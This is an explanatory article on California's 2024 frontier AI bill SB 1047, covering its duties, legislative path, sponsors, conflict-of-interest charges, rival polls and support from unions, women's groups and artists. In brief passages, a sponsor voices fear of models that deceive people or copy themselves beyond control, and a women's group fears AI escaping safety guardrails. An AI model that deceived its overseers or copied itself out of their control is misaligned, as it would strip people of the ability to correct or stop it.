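# How civil-society groups divided over SB 1047, California's 2024 frontier AI bill

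## What was SB 1047, and how did groups take positions on it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. It was aimed at frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was its author. Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, and its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, later co-sponsored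 SB 1047 with Economic Security California Action, an economic-justice group, and Encode Justice, a youth group.

Two labels help describe how nonprofits and unions divided over SB 1047. Safety groups are mainly concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI, including existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over humanity's future). Harms-focused groups are mainly concerned with what AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and job loss. Many organisations that took a position fit neither label. For instance, a service workers' union and a Latino community foundation supported the bill, and neither exists mainly to work on AI.

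### What the bill required

The central duties fell on developers of covered models. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power for that training cost over $100 million at market prices. A company also became the developer of a new covered model if it fine-tuned someone else's covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds by regulation, but not the dollar thresholds, which would only track inflation. A small company or a university laboratory could therefore be fairly sure of staying outside the law.

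No model on the market was that large when the Assembly took up the bill. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill for a hearing on 18 June, estimated that the computing power used to train the most advanced models of the day was about a tenth of the threshold. Staff thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, could cause the kind of harm the bill was meant to prevent. They also noted that the European Union had set a comparable threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

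The bill's term for that kind of harm was "critical harm", and it came in four kinds:

- mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties, or damage on the same scale, from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
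- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The list of harms did not cover a hiring program that screens out older applicants, a faked intimate image or a call centre that replaces its staff with software, and much of the later argument about the bill stems from that omission.

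Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol. It had to describe the developer's protections, its tests for whether the model or a modified version posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions for shutting the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The developer had to put senior people in charge of compliance and review the protocol every year. It also had to publish a copy, with trade secrets and security-sensitive passages redacted, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. The developer had to test the model before release, and if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The bill judged most of these duties by "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence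 cases.

The shutdown requirement, often called a "kill switch", attracted more attention than any other duty. The bill required developers to be able to promptly stop training a covered model, and to stop every copy and derivative under their control. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines. That limit mattered to open-source developers, who release models for anyone to download and modify.

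From 2026, the bill would have required the developer to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The developer would also have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. These incidents included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour) if the theft raised the risk of critical harm.

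The whistleblower protections applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. Developers could not prevent workers from reporting a breach to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for reporting one. These protections also covered contractors, as well as unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Workers could also report an AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be a covered model and the employer had broken no law. Developers had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give anyone who used it a monthly update.

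The know-your-customer rule applied to a different set of companies, the operators of large computing clusters. Whenever a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It also had to log the internet addresses from which the customer connected, keep the records for seven years, give them to the Attorney General on request, and be able to shut down the customer's work. The rule covered clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size would take about twelve days at full capacity to reach 10^26 operations, so the rule applied almost only to industrial data centres. One clause allowed operators to accept a corporate contact instead of a named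 individual, which would have limited the personal data they held.

CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups, was the part of the bill that offered something to people who would never train a frontier model. The final text required only a plan for the cluster, which a 14-member consortium would have drawn up by January 2026. Members would have come from a pool that included universities, labour organisations, ethicists and consumer advocates. The University of California was the preferred home for the cluster. Even the planning depended on money from a future state budget.

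The bill made the Attorney General responsible for enforcement. If a breach caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for a later breach. For a model right at the threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. Cluster operators and auditors faced far smaller fines, with a maximum of $50,000 for an operator's first breach and $10 million in total for related breaches. The Attorney General could also ask a court for damages or an order to comply. A developer that neglected its duties without hurting or endangering anyone was at greater risk of such an order than of the percentage penalties.

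### From introduction to veto

Wiener first proposed the idea in September 2023 in SB 294, a placeholder bill declaring an intent to legislate. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the early version, which had no cost threshold. Developers would have had to decide before training whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities, and certify the answer under penalty of perjury to a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

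The full Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, a record of roll calls, the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 8 to 0 on 18 June and the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it 9 to 1 on 2 July. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed to the changes 30 to 9 on 29 August. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline.

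Two rounds of amendments mattered to nonprofit groups. In June the privacy committee removed the "limited duty exemption", which had let developers certify for themselves, before training, that a model would be harmless and so avoid most of the bill's duties. Committee staff agreed with the California Chamber of Commerce that nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, though the Chamber presumably wanted a different remedy. The committee also required outside audits from 2028, which strengthened the bill for groups that distrusted company self-assessment. For open-source developers, it limited the shutdown duty to copies the original developer controlled and reserved a seat on a new supervisory board.

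Wiener's own amendments followed on 15 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents them as a response to industry, academic and open-source critics. Nathan Calvin, who wrote it, was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so this is a sponsor's account of its own concessions. The successive versions of the bill in *SB 1047*, a page kept by the nonprofit news outlet CalMatters, generally support that account, with one exception. Wiener gave up the Frontier Model Division and divided its work between the Attorney General and an existing agency. He also dropped the perjury penalty and reduced CalCompute from a project the state would commission to a plan that depended on funding. The exception is that he made the bill stricter by bringing the audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

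The version that reached the floor in late August also differed from the June text in other ways. It required developers to take reasonable care, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. It also required them to publish their protocols, while the June text had only required them to file a copy with the regulator. The August version expanded whistleblower protection but dropped a rule requiring developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, which Economic Security California Action had supported as a check on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nonprofit supporters therefore ended up with a bill that was more transparent to the public than the June version but had no dedicated regulator.

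### How a group takes a position in Sacramento

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes or promotes it, and the legislator who carries it is called the author. This differs from Congress, where the sponsor is the legislator who introduces the bill. California sponsors typically help with drafting, find witnesses and recruit other supporters, so sponsoring a bill is a much bigger commitment than signing a letter.

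Other organisations write to the committee before it hears the bill, and its staff list them by position at the end of the committee analysis. They can also attend the hearing, but have little time there to explain their positions. At the Assembly Judiciary hearing on 2 July, the chair allowed each side two main witnesses, with about two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Everyone else could give only their name, organisation and position.

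Between plain support and plain opposition are two conditional positions. A group that takes a "support if amended" position will support the bill if the bill's author makes particular changes. Until then, it withholds its support but does not count as an opponent. A group that takes an "oppose unless amended" position counts as an opponent until the author makes the changes it wants.

A group can change its position when a bill is amended. CalChamber (2024), the Chamber of Commerce's summary of the 2024 session, describes an example involving an unrelated bill on rodent poisons. The Chamber opposed that bill until its author removed a provision for private lawsuits, and then became neutral.

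Once a bill has passed, the campaign shifts to the governor, who may veto it. Newsom vetoed nearly 16 per cent of the roughly 1,200 bills he received in 2024 (CalMatters, 2024). Letters sent at this stage come too late to appear on any committee's list. Two women's groups, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA sent Newsom such letters in favour of SB 1047. None of the three is on the June list, so that list alone makes the coalition look narrower than it became.

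### Who had registered by June 2024

The list for the 18 June hearing has 62 names. The table sorts them by what each organisation chiefly does.

| Position | Kind of organisation | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Safety groups, including student groups | 13 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Redwood Research, MIT AI Alignment |
| Support | Companies and investors | 20 | Elicit, Gladstone AI, Mythos Ventures |
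| Support | Economic-justice, youth, labour, community and political groups | 5 | Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice, SEIU California |
| Support | Universities | 1 | Chapman University |
| Support if amended | Digital-rights groups | 2 | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Oakland Privacy |
| Oppose unless amended | Trade associations | 2 | BSA The Software Alliance, California Life Sciences |
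| Oppose | Business and trade associations | 17 | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress |
| Oppose | Insurance and managed-care companies | 2 | Allied Managed Care |

Some of the classifications are rough. Gladstone AI, for example, is a company whose business is AI risk, and it could reasonably be grouped with the safety groups. Such cases do not change the main pattern. Every outright opponent was a business or spoke for businesses, including the Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group despite its name. The only nonprofit advocacy groups on the list with reservations were the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, which had asked for amendments. Of the 39 names in support, 33 were safety groups or companies. In June, the broader civic coalition that the bill's supporters later pointed to consisted of five organisations, two of them sponsors.

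The number of groups on each side is a poor measure of influence, since SEIU California, the state council of a very large service workers' union, and a student club at Harvard each count as one name. The list for the April hearing, which CalMatters reproduces, had 41 supporters and nine opponents. By June there were 19 outright opponents. The new ones included associations of fuel retailers, land-title insurers and traffic-barricade suppliers, which had little direct stake in frontier models. The Chamber of Commerce was writing on behalf of a coalition, and its recruiting probably explains most of the growth.

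The list of supporters also changed, though less. SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University were new in June. Five April supporters were no longer listed, including a council of ironworkers' unions and the Future of Life Institute, the safety group behind a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. These groups may not have changed their minds, because each committee's staff draw up their own list. Official summaries of the coalition are no more reliable. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee staff described the supporters as "a host of tech companies and labor organizations", although the ironworkers' council was then the only labour body on the list.

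The August amendments did not win over the main business opponents. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members on 23 August, the Chamber and its allies said they were still strongly opposed and that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill. They wanted a national approach instead.

It is harder to tell why an organisation took no position. TechEquity, a California group that works on technology's effects on housing and jobs, is on neither the April nor the June list, although staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted its principles for AI policy in their analysis of the bill. TechEquity may have been indifferent, had private doubts, or had a small staff busy with other bills, and the lists don't show which.

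## Why did three different kinds of group sponsor the bill?

The three sponsors of SB 1047 had different concerns, but all thought AI companies would not restrain themselves unless a law made them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund feared that competition would push developers to release systems capable of mass harm. Economic Security California Action objected to a few corporations controlling a technology that everyone else would depend on. Encode Justice wanted young people to have a say in decisions because they would live with the results longest.

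### The sponsors before 2024

Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, ran the Center for AI Safety, the research charity behind the Action Fund. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast episode from May 2024, Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel and main spokesperson on the bill, explained why the Center had set up the fund. Policymakers, including Wiener, had been asking the Center for help, but American tax law restricts how much a charity can lobby, so the Center created a separate body that could. The Action Fund was too new to have much of a legislative record.

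Calvin supported the bill because he feared particular kinds of disaster, most of all biological attacks, attacks on critical infrastructure, and models that deceive people or copy themselves and become hard to bring back under control. He told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that people could support the bill without finding stories of a murderous AI plausible. He also thought the bill was modest. It did not include licences for developers, government testing, or strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit with a podcast on global risks, in August 2024 that many people in AI safety wanted stronger measures such as these.

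Economic Security California Action, directed by Teri Olle, came to AI from economic policy. It is an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, part of a national network best known for promoting guaranteed income, meaning regular cash payments with few or no conditions. When Wiener introduced the bill, Economic Security California Action (2024) argued that the cost of computing power shut out people who might make the next breakthrough in science or medicine, and that a public computing cluster would give them access. This argument did not depend on AI models ever threatening mass casualties.

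Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020, as a teenager, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerised risk assessments. SB 1047 did not cover the kind of harm that the group first campaigned against. By 2024 Encode Justice had about a thousand young members around the world, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to AI safety whose account of the campaign relies on anonymous supporters of the bill.

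Revanur gave her reason for sponsoring the bill in the press release that launched it, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. She said that the bill would protect her generation and later ones, and that she was pleased young people had contributed to it. Her colleague Sunny Gandhi developed the point in *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation*, a commentary for CalMatters. He wrote that social media companies had grown without regulation, and that this had led to a mental health crisis, election interference and lost privacy. He did not want his generation to go through the same thing with AI.

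### How the alliance formed

Wiener was interested in AI risk before he had any sponsors. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the senator had learned about the subject from conversations in San Francisco, where people talked about it constantly at social gatherings. Astral Codex Ten, quoting the New York Times, says he attended a series of "A.I. salons" in 2023 with young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists.

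SB 294, the intent bill Senator Scott Wiener published in September 2023, already contained much of what became SB 1047. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, his office described safety testing for the most advanced models, liability for foreseeable harm, know-your-customer checks by cloud companies, and CalCompute. His office named no sponsors, but it said that the Alignment Research Center, a safety group founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, had been consulted, and it quoted praise from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which studies the long-run effects of AI. Safety researchers therefore contributed to the idea before any of the three sponsors had publicly joined.

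In the same release, Wiener promised to fill in the details with researchers, industry leaders, security experts and labour leaders. His list did not include civil rights or privacy groups. This was one sentence in a press release, and he may not have meant the list to be complete, but it gives some idea of whom he expected to work with.

Wiener then approached three groups for help turning the outline into a full bill. In Calvin's words, they put "additional technical meat on the bones". By February 2024 all three were listed as sponsors.

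How the sponsors reached agreement is less clear. Astral Codex Ten says that somebody made "some kind of deal" to combine the safety movement's wish list with Economic Security's, and it credits Economic Security with the idea of CalCompute. The dates make this account doubtful, because CalCompute was already in SB 294. Wiener's office also said that CalCompute built on Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud. Economic Security may have talked to Wiener privately before SB 294, but it seems more likely that he first put safety rules and a public computing cluster in one bill, then found sponsors who cared about each.

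### Who wrote the text

Brandon Gorrell made the strongest claim about authorship in July 2024, when he argued in Pirate Wires, a technology news site, that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". His main evidence was Calvin's podcast interview, but in it Calvin said that the sponsors gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Although Calvin had an obvious reason to credit the senator, the interview shows only that the Action Fund was closely involved, as sponsors in Sacramento normally are.

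Hendrycks was also involved, and the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The American Prospect that he "helped craft" the bill. Gorrell noted that Hendrycks posted a detailed defence of its provisions shortly after it was introduced and testified for it before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July. Wiener later said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill. These accounts don't show who wrote any particular clause.

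By August the bill also contained ideas from outside the sponsoring groups. The Future of Life Institute had asked for independent audits in the spring, because big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee took up the suggestion in April, and the Assembly's privacy committee made audits compulsory in June. Anthropic, which the bill was likely to cover, asked for a long list of changes, and Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener had accepted a good fraction of them in some form. Wiener dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, which had worried Anthropic, though Calvin said the state's budget deficit was also a reason to cut costs.

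Some critics thought instead that the largest technology companies had drafted the bill to keep out competitors. Transformer, an AI news site, reported that Wiener dismissed this at a public meeting, pointing out that the big companies "have not been cheerleading for this bill". He was probably right, since their trade associations were lobbying against it.

### Which provisions suited which sponsor

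The uniform-pricing rule, which also banned price discrimination, is the provision that most clearly matches a sponsor's interest. Economic Security told the Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter that it wanted the rule because Amazon, Google and Microsoft could offer better deals to firms they favoured. The three companies controlled the cloud computing and large models that smaller AI companies needed, and owned businesses that competed with those smaller companies. Wiener's office had not mentioned pricing when it outlined SB 294, and the rule appeared only after Economic Security had joined. It is reasonable to infer that Economic Security asked for it, though neither the letter nor Wiener's launch release says so.

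Economic Security California Action's interest in CalCompute, the bill's proposed computing cluster, is also well documented, though the idea came from elsewhere. When the Senate passed the bill in May, the group mentioned the cluster in the subheading of its statement, but none of the safety duties. Other groups liked CalCompute too. The Chamber of Progress praised it while opposing the bill. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group, raised a concern about corporate power. It worried that the cluster might have to rely on private donations, which would probably come from the companies the bill was supposed to regulate.

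Safety testing was the Action Fund's main concern. In a letter quoted in June by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it wrote of "serious risks that the most powerful systems might pose", and warned that without a clear framework Californians' safety and national security could suffer. In the same sentence, it praised the bill for "leveling the playing field for academics and startups", so it was supporting its partner's priorities as well as its own. Encode Justice's letter concentrated on the safety duties of testing, cybersecurity, limits on dangerous capabilities, and monitoring after release. No provision was specifically about young people, and Encode Justice's interest in the bill has to be inferred from its general argument about the future.

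Economic Security remained a sponsor after the August amendments weakened its own part of the bill. Wiener removed the pricing rule and reduced CalCompute to a plan. On 28 August, in Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), Olle still said that the bill "democratizes access to AI development through CalCompute". This was a generous description, since the text no longer required anyone to build the cluster. Perhaps she thought that holding large companies to account was reason enough to support the bill, or perhaps a sponsor cannot easily withdraw two weeks before the final vote.

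The group's interest in CalCompute outlasted the bill, however. In January 2025 the Economic Security Project argued in a commentary for CalMatters (2025) that the idea should survive the veto, and its California affiliate later co-sponsored SB 53, which revived the plan.

The sponsors' public statements differed most in whom they blamed. After the Assembly vote, Olle said in a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, that it was time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power". In the same release, Calvin blamed no one, saying that testing and guardrails would help both safety and innovation and thanking industry, academics and open-source developers for their engagement. In the sponsors' joint release a month later, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), Calvin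 called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety", while Olle blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry".

This difference was probably due partly to audience. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Calvin criticised the companies much more harshly. He said that, left to themselves, they would choose money and speed over safety, and that some executives who asked for regulation really wanted to certify their own good behaviour. Olle could have said the same, but she would presumably have added that the companies were too powerful even when their products were safe, an argument the Action Fund did not make.

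### The charges about money and motive

Some opponents saw the coalition as a front for wealthy donors attached to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. The charge had some basis, since Pirate Wires reported that the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was the movement's best-known funder, and its money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. But these grants went to the charity, and Pirate Wires gave no figure for the Action Fund.

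Supporters replied that Wiener had started the process and approached the sponsors, and that the coalition was much wider than one movement. Astral Codex Ten, which calls the safety side "we", joked that Economic Security "isn't part of our conspiracy", more or less conceding that the Center for AI Safety belonged to the movement. Pirate Wires offered no evidence that the same donors paid for Economic Security or Encode Justice.

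The charge therefore fairly describes one sponsor's parent organisation, and safety researchers clearly influenced Wiener's first outline. But it does not explain why a group that works on guaranteed income would support the bill, and it is irrelevant to whether companies should have to test their models. On the other side, Lovely calculated that three House Democrats from Silicon Valley who signed a letter against SB 1047 had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI and software companies, their employees and investors. Lovely is an effective altruist himself, according to Astral Codex Ten, and career donations do not show why anyone signed the letter.

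Suspicion about safety advocates' motives continued after the bill failed. Maxwell Zeff reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025) that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI had accused some advocates of serving their own interests or those of billionaires. The groups he spoke to saw the accusations as an attempt to intimidate them.

The accusation against Hendrycks was more specific. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for testing and protecting AI models, and it announced itself in mid-July 2024, two weeks after he had testified for the bill. Pirate Wires argued that SB 1047 would create a market for the company's products, and that Hendrycks could profit from rules he had helped to write. Hendrycks answered that the bill's audits would check whether developers had followed their own procedures, much as an accounting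 firm would, and that Gray Swan had no plans to offer them. Gorrell objected that an auditor would need test results, which Gray Swan's tools could produce.

On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it had no position on SB 1047 and would never be a compliance auditor.

There is no evidence that Hendrycks shaped the bill to benefit Gray Swan, and the Assembly's privacy committee added the compulsory audits. But the duty to test models was in the bill from the start, and a company selling testing tools might well have gained from it. Critics had good reason to raise the matter while he owned a share of the company. After he gave up his share, they could point only to his unpaid role there.

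Hendrycks was also a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which the bill might well have covered. He told Time that he took a salary of $1 a year and held no equity in xAI, to avoid conflicts of interest. According to a correction in Astral Codex Ten, he said he had turned down about $20 million in xAI equity. The blog had originally credited him with giving away that amount in AI shares after the criticism over Gray Swan, but according to the correction, his Gray Swan stake was worth far less.

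### What the polls asked

Both sides used polls to claim that the public agreed with them. The sponsors' main figure, 77 per cent support, came from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The Action Fund commissioned the poll, according to The American Prospect. The firm interviewed 800 likely voters in English and Spanish, by telephone and online, between 18 and 22 May.

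Respondents read that the proposal would require companies developing "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" to test them for safety risks before release. If the tests showed a system could cause catastrophic harm, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards, and the Attorney General could hold it accountable if it didn't. The examples given were disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid and creating biological weapons. This description accurately summarized the bill's main duty but left out its costs and any argument against it. Support rose to 82 per cent after respondents heard more about the main provisions.

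The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a rival poll in August. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported that 46 per cent of likely voters opposed SB 1047 and 28 per cent supported it. His firm, Bold Decision, surveyed 1,005 people online between 9 and 12 August. In its question about the bill, the firm told them that SB 1047 would create a state agency to decide how AI models could be developed, and that small startups could face fines in the tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". It also told them that some people thought such rules would drive investment and jobs out of California. In an earlier question, it had told them that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state within five years, which is hard to believe because California has only around 19 million workers.

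The part about a new agency had some truth, because Wiener did not drop the Frontier Model Division until three days after the poll closed. The part about startups was badly misleading, since few small startups could afford to train or fine-tune a covered model. A spokesperson for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question drew on the bill's language about penalties. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring", and Olle called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst".

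The fairest poll on the bill came in September, when Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, and Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a critic of the bill, wrote the questions together. Their main question described the bill's requirements and then gave an argument from each side, including the worry that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it.

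In the same week, Economic Security's national organisation commissioned a YouGov poll of registered voters across the country. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) describes the bill in almost the same words as the sponsors' May poll. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports a similar result, with 80 per cent in favour.

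| Poll, 2024 | Who was behind it | Sample | Margin of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 800 likely California voters | ±3.5 points | 77% support |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | Promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | ±3.1 points | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| YouGov, 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | ±3.1 points | 80% support |
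| AIPI and Dean Ball, 13–14 September | One supporter and one critic of AI regulation | 1,018 likely California voters | ±3.5 points | 62% support, 25% oppose |

The differences between the California results are far too large to be sampling error, and the wording of the questions probably explains most of them. About six in ten Californians seem to have supported the bill after hearing a short case for and against it, but some of that support was weak. When AIPI told its respondents which politicians, scientists and organisations stood on each side, only 48 per cent sided with the supporters, while 33 per cent sided with the critics.

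The sponsors continued to use the higher number. Their release on the veto listed "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition, alongside unions and academics. In the same release, Gandhi warned that AI might soon disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. The question that produced the 77% figure had given the same three examples in the same order.

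## Why did unions, women's groups and Hollywood artists support it?

Several unions, two women's groups and well over a hundred Hollywood artists supported SB 1047, even though it would not have protected anyone's job, pay or likeness. Some feared the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. Most also distrusted the companies building AI, often because of earlier fights over film contracts, social media and deepfakes (faked images, video or audio of real people).

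### Who joined, and when

SEIU California and the Latino Community Foundation had registered their support by June 2024. Performers and women's groups followed in September, when the bill had passed and was awaiting Newsom's decision. SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers, posted a call for support on X on 10 September. A day later, *One of California's most influential unions weighs in on AI safety bill* (Lovely, 2024), a report for The Verge, revealed letters to the governor from SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her. NOW is the largest feminist organisation in the United States, with around 500,000 members. Fund Her is a political action committee that helps progressive women win office in California.

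More people joined the bill's supporters over the next two weeks. NOW took part in an online press conference that Wiener held with youth groups and doctors, according to *In Dreamforce 'stunt,' Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*, a news item on NOW's website. On 19 September the president of NAVA, an association of voice actors, wrote to Newsom together with a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit research group.

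The artists released their open letter on 24 September. It had more than 125 signatures, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI ...* (2024). Ava DuVernay, Pedro Pascal and Shonda Rhimes also signed. *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* (Lovely, 2024) lists further signatories from SAG-AFTRA, including its president, Fran Drescher; its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland; its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher; and 12 members of its national board. By the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors counted more than 180 artists.

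Labour's position is harder to establish. In their release on the veto, the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, named five labour bodies as supporters: SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the United Food and Commercial Workers, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. The Federation, usually called the California Labor Federation, is the umbrella body for unions in the state, so its support would have mattered more than that of most single unions. It was not on the April or June lists of registered supporters. The actors Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt also named it as a supporter after the veto, but they had campaigned for the bill and could have taken the claim from the sponsors. The Federation probably endorsed the bill late, though the sponsors gave no date or reason.

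Other large unions appear to have taken no position. The Teamsters are not on the April or June lists, and the sponsors did not name them in September. The sponsors did not name the Writers Guild of America either, although its members had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI. No union registered against the bill in June. It is therefore too strong to say that labour as a whole supported SB 1047, but nothing suggests that any part of organised labour opposed it.

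### The reasons they gave

SAG-AFTRA began with harms its members had already suffered. It told Newsom that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", and gave deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses as examples. It did not claim that SB 1047 addressed those harms, and explained that the bill would require developers to test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. The union called the bill "a measured first step" towards protecting its members and the public. It implied that performers had been among the first people AI hurt and did not want to wait for something worse.

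NOW relied on the warnings of AI experts. Its president, Christian Nunes, wrote that the dangers they described "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". That is plausible, but it is a reason to prevent disasters of many kinds and has little to do with AI in particular. Nunes told Lovely more directly by telephone that NOW got involved because it worried about what unregulated AI could do to women. NOW had previously campaigned for bans on nonconsensual deepfakes.

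Fund Her came closest to the safety groups' view. It warned of a "race to develop the first independent thinking AI" and said that once somebody had won it, "it will be too late to impose safety guardrails", a version of the fear that people could permanently lose control of AI. Like NOW, Fund Her also compared AI to social media, which had grown without regulation. Its founder, Valerie McGinty, told Lovely that social media had done children "incredible harm" that was hard to reverse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice had made the same comparison on behalf of young people, and it may have been the argument that the different parts of the coalition shared most easily.

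In the voice actors' letter (NAVA Voices, 2024), NAVA's president and his co-signatory asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 together with AB 2013, a bill that required AI developers to publish information about their training data. They wanted "transparency and accountability" from an industry that they thought could not regulate itself, and they cited a fall in public trust in AI from 50 to 35 per cent. They did not mention catastrophe or say that SB 1047 concerned weapons or cyberattacks.

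The artists, by contrast, put catastrophic risks first. They wrote that grave threats from AI were no longer "the stuff of science fiction" and cited an open letter in which more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies had warned about biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. They also attacked the bill's "billionaire opponents" and asked Newsom to stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants".

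| Supporter | Letter sent or made public, 2024 | Danger named | Other main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | 11 September | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | AI had already harmed its members |
| NOW | 11 September | Dangers described by AI experts | Women would suffer more than others |
| Fund Her | 11 September | AI that thinks independently | Nobody had regulated social media in time |
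| NAVA and a Center for AI and Digital Policy fellow | 19 September | None in particular | Companies should be transparent and accountable |
| Hollywood artists | 24 September | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | A few companies had too much power |

All five letters were addressed to Governor Newsom, with arguments chosen to persuade him. NOW reminded him that women had voted for him "time and time again". The artists, some of whom had helped him survive a recall election in 2021, wrote, "We voted for you." What the signatories said elsewhere is therefore a useful check on their letters.

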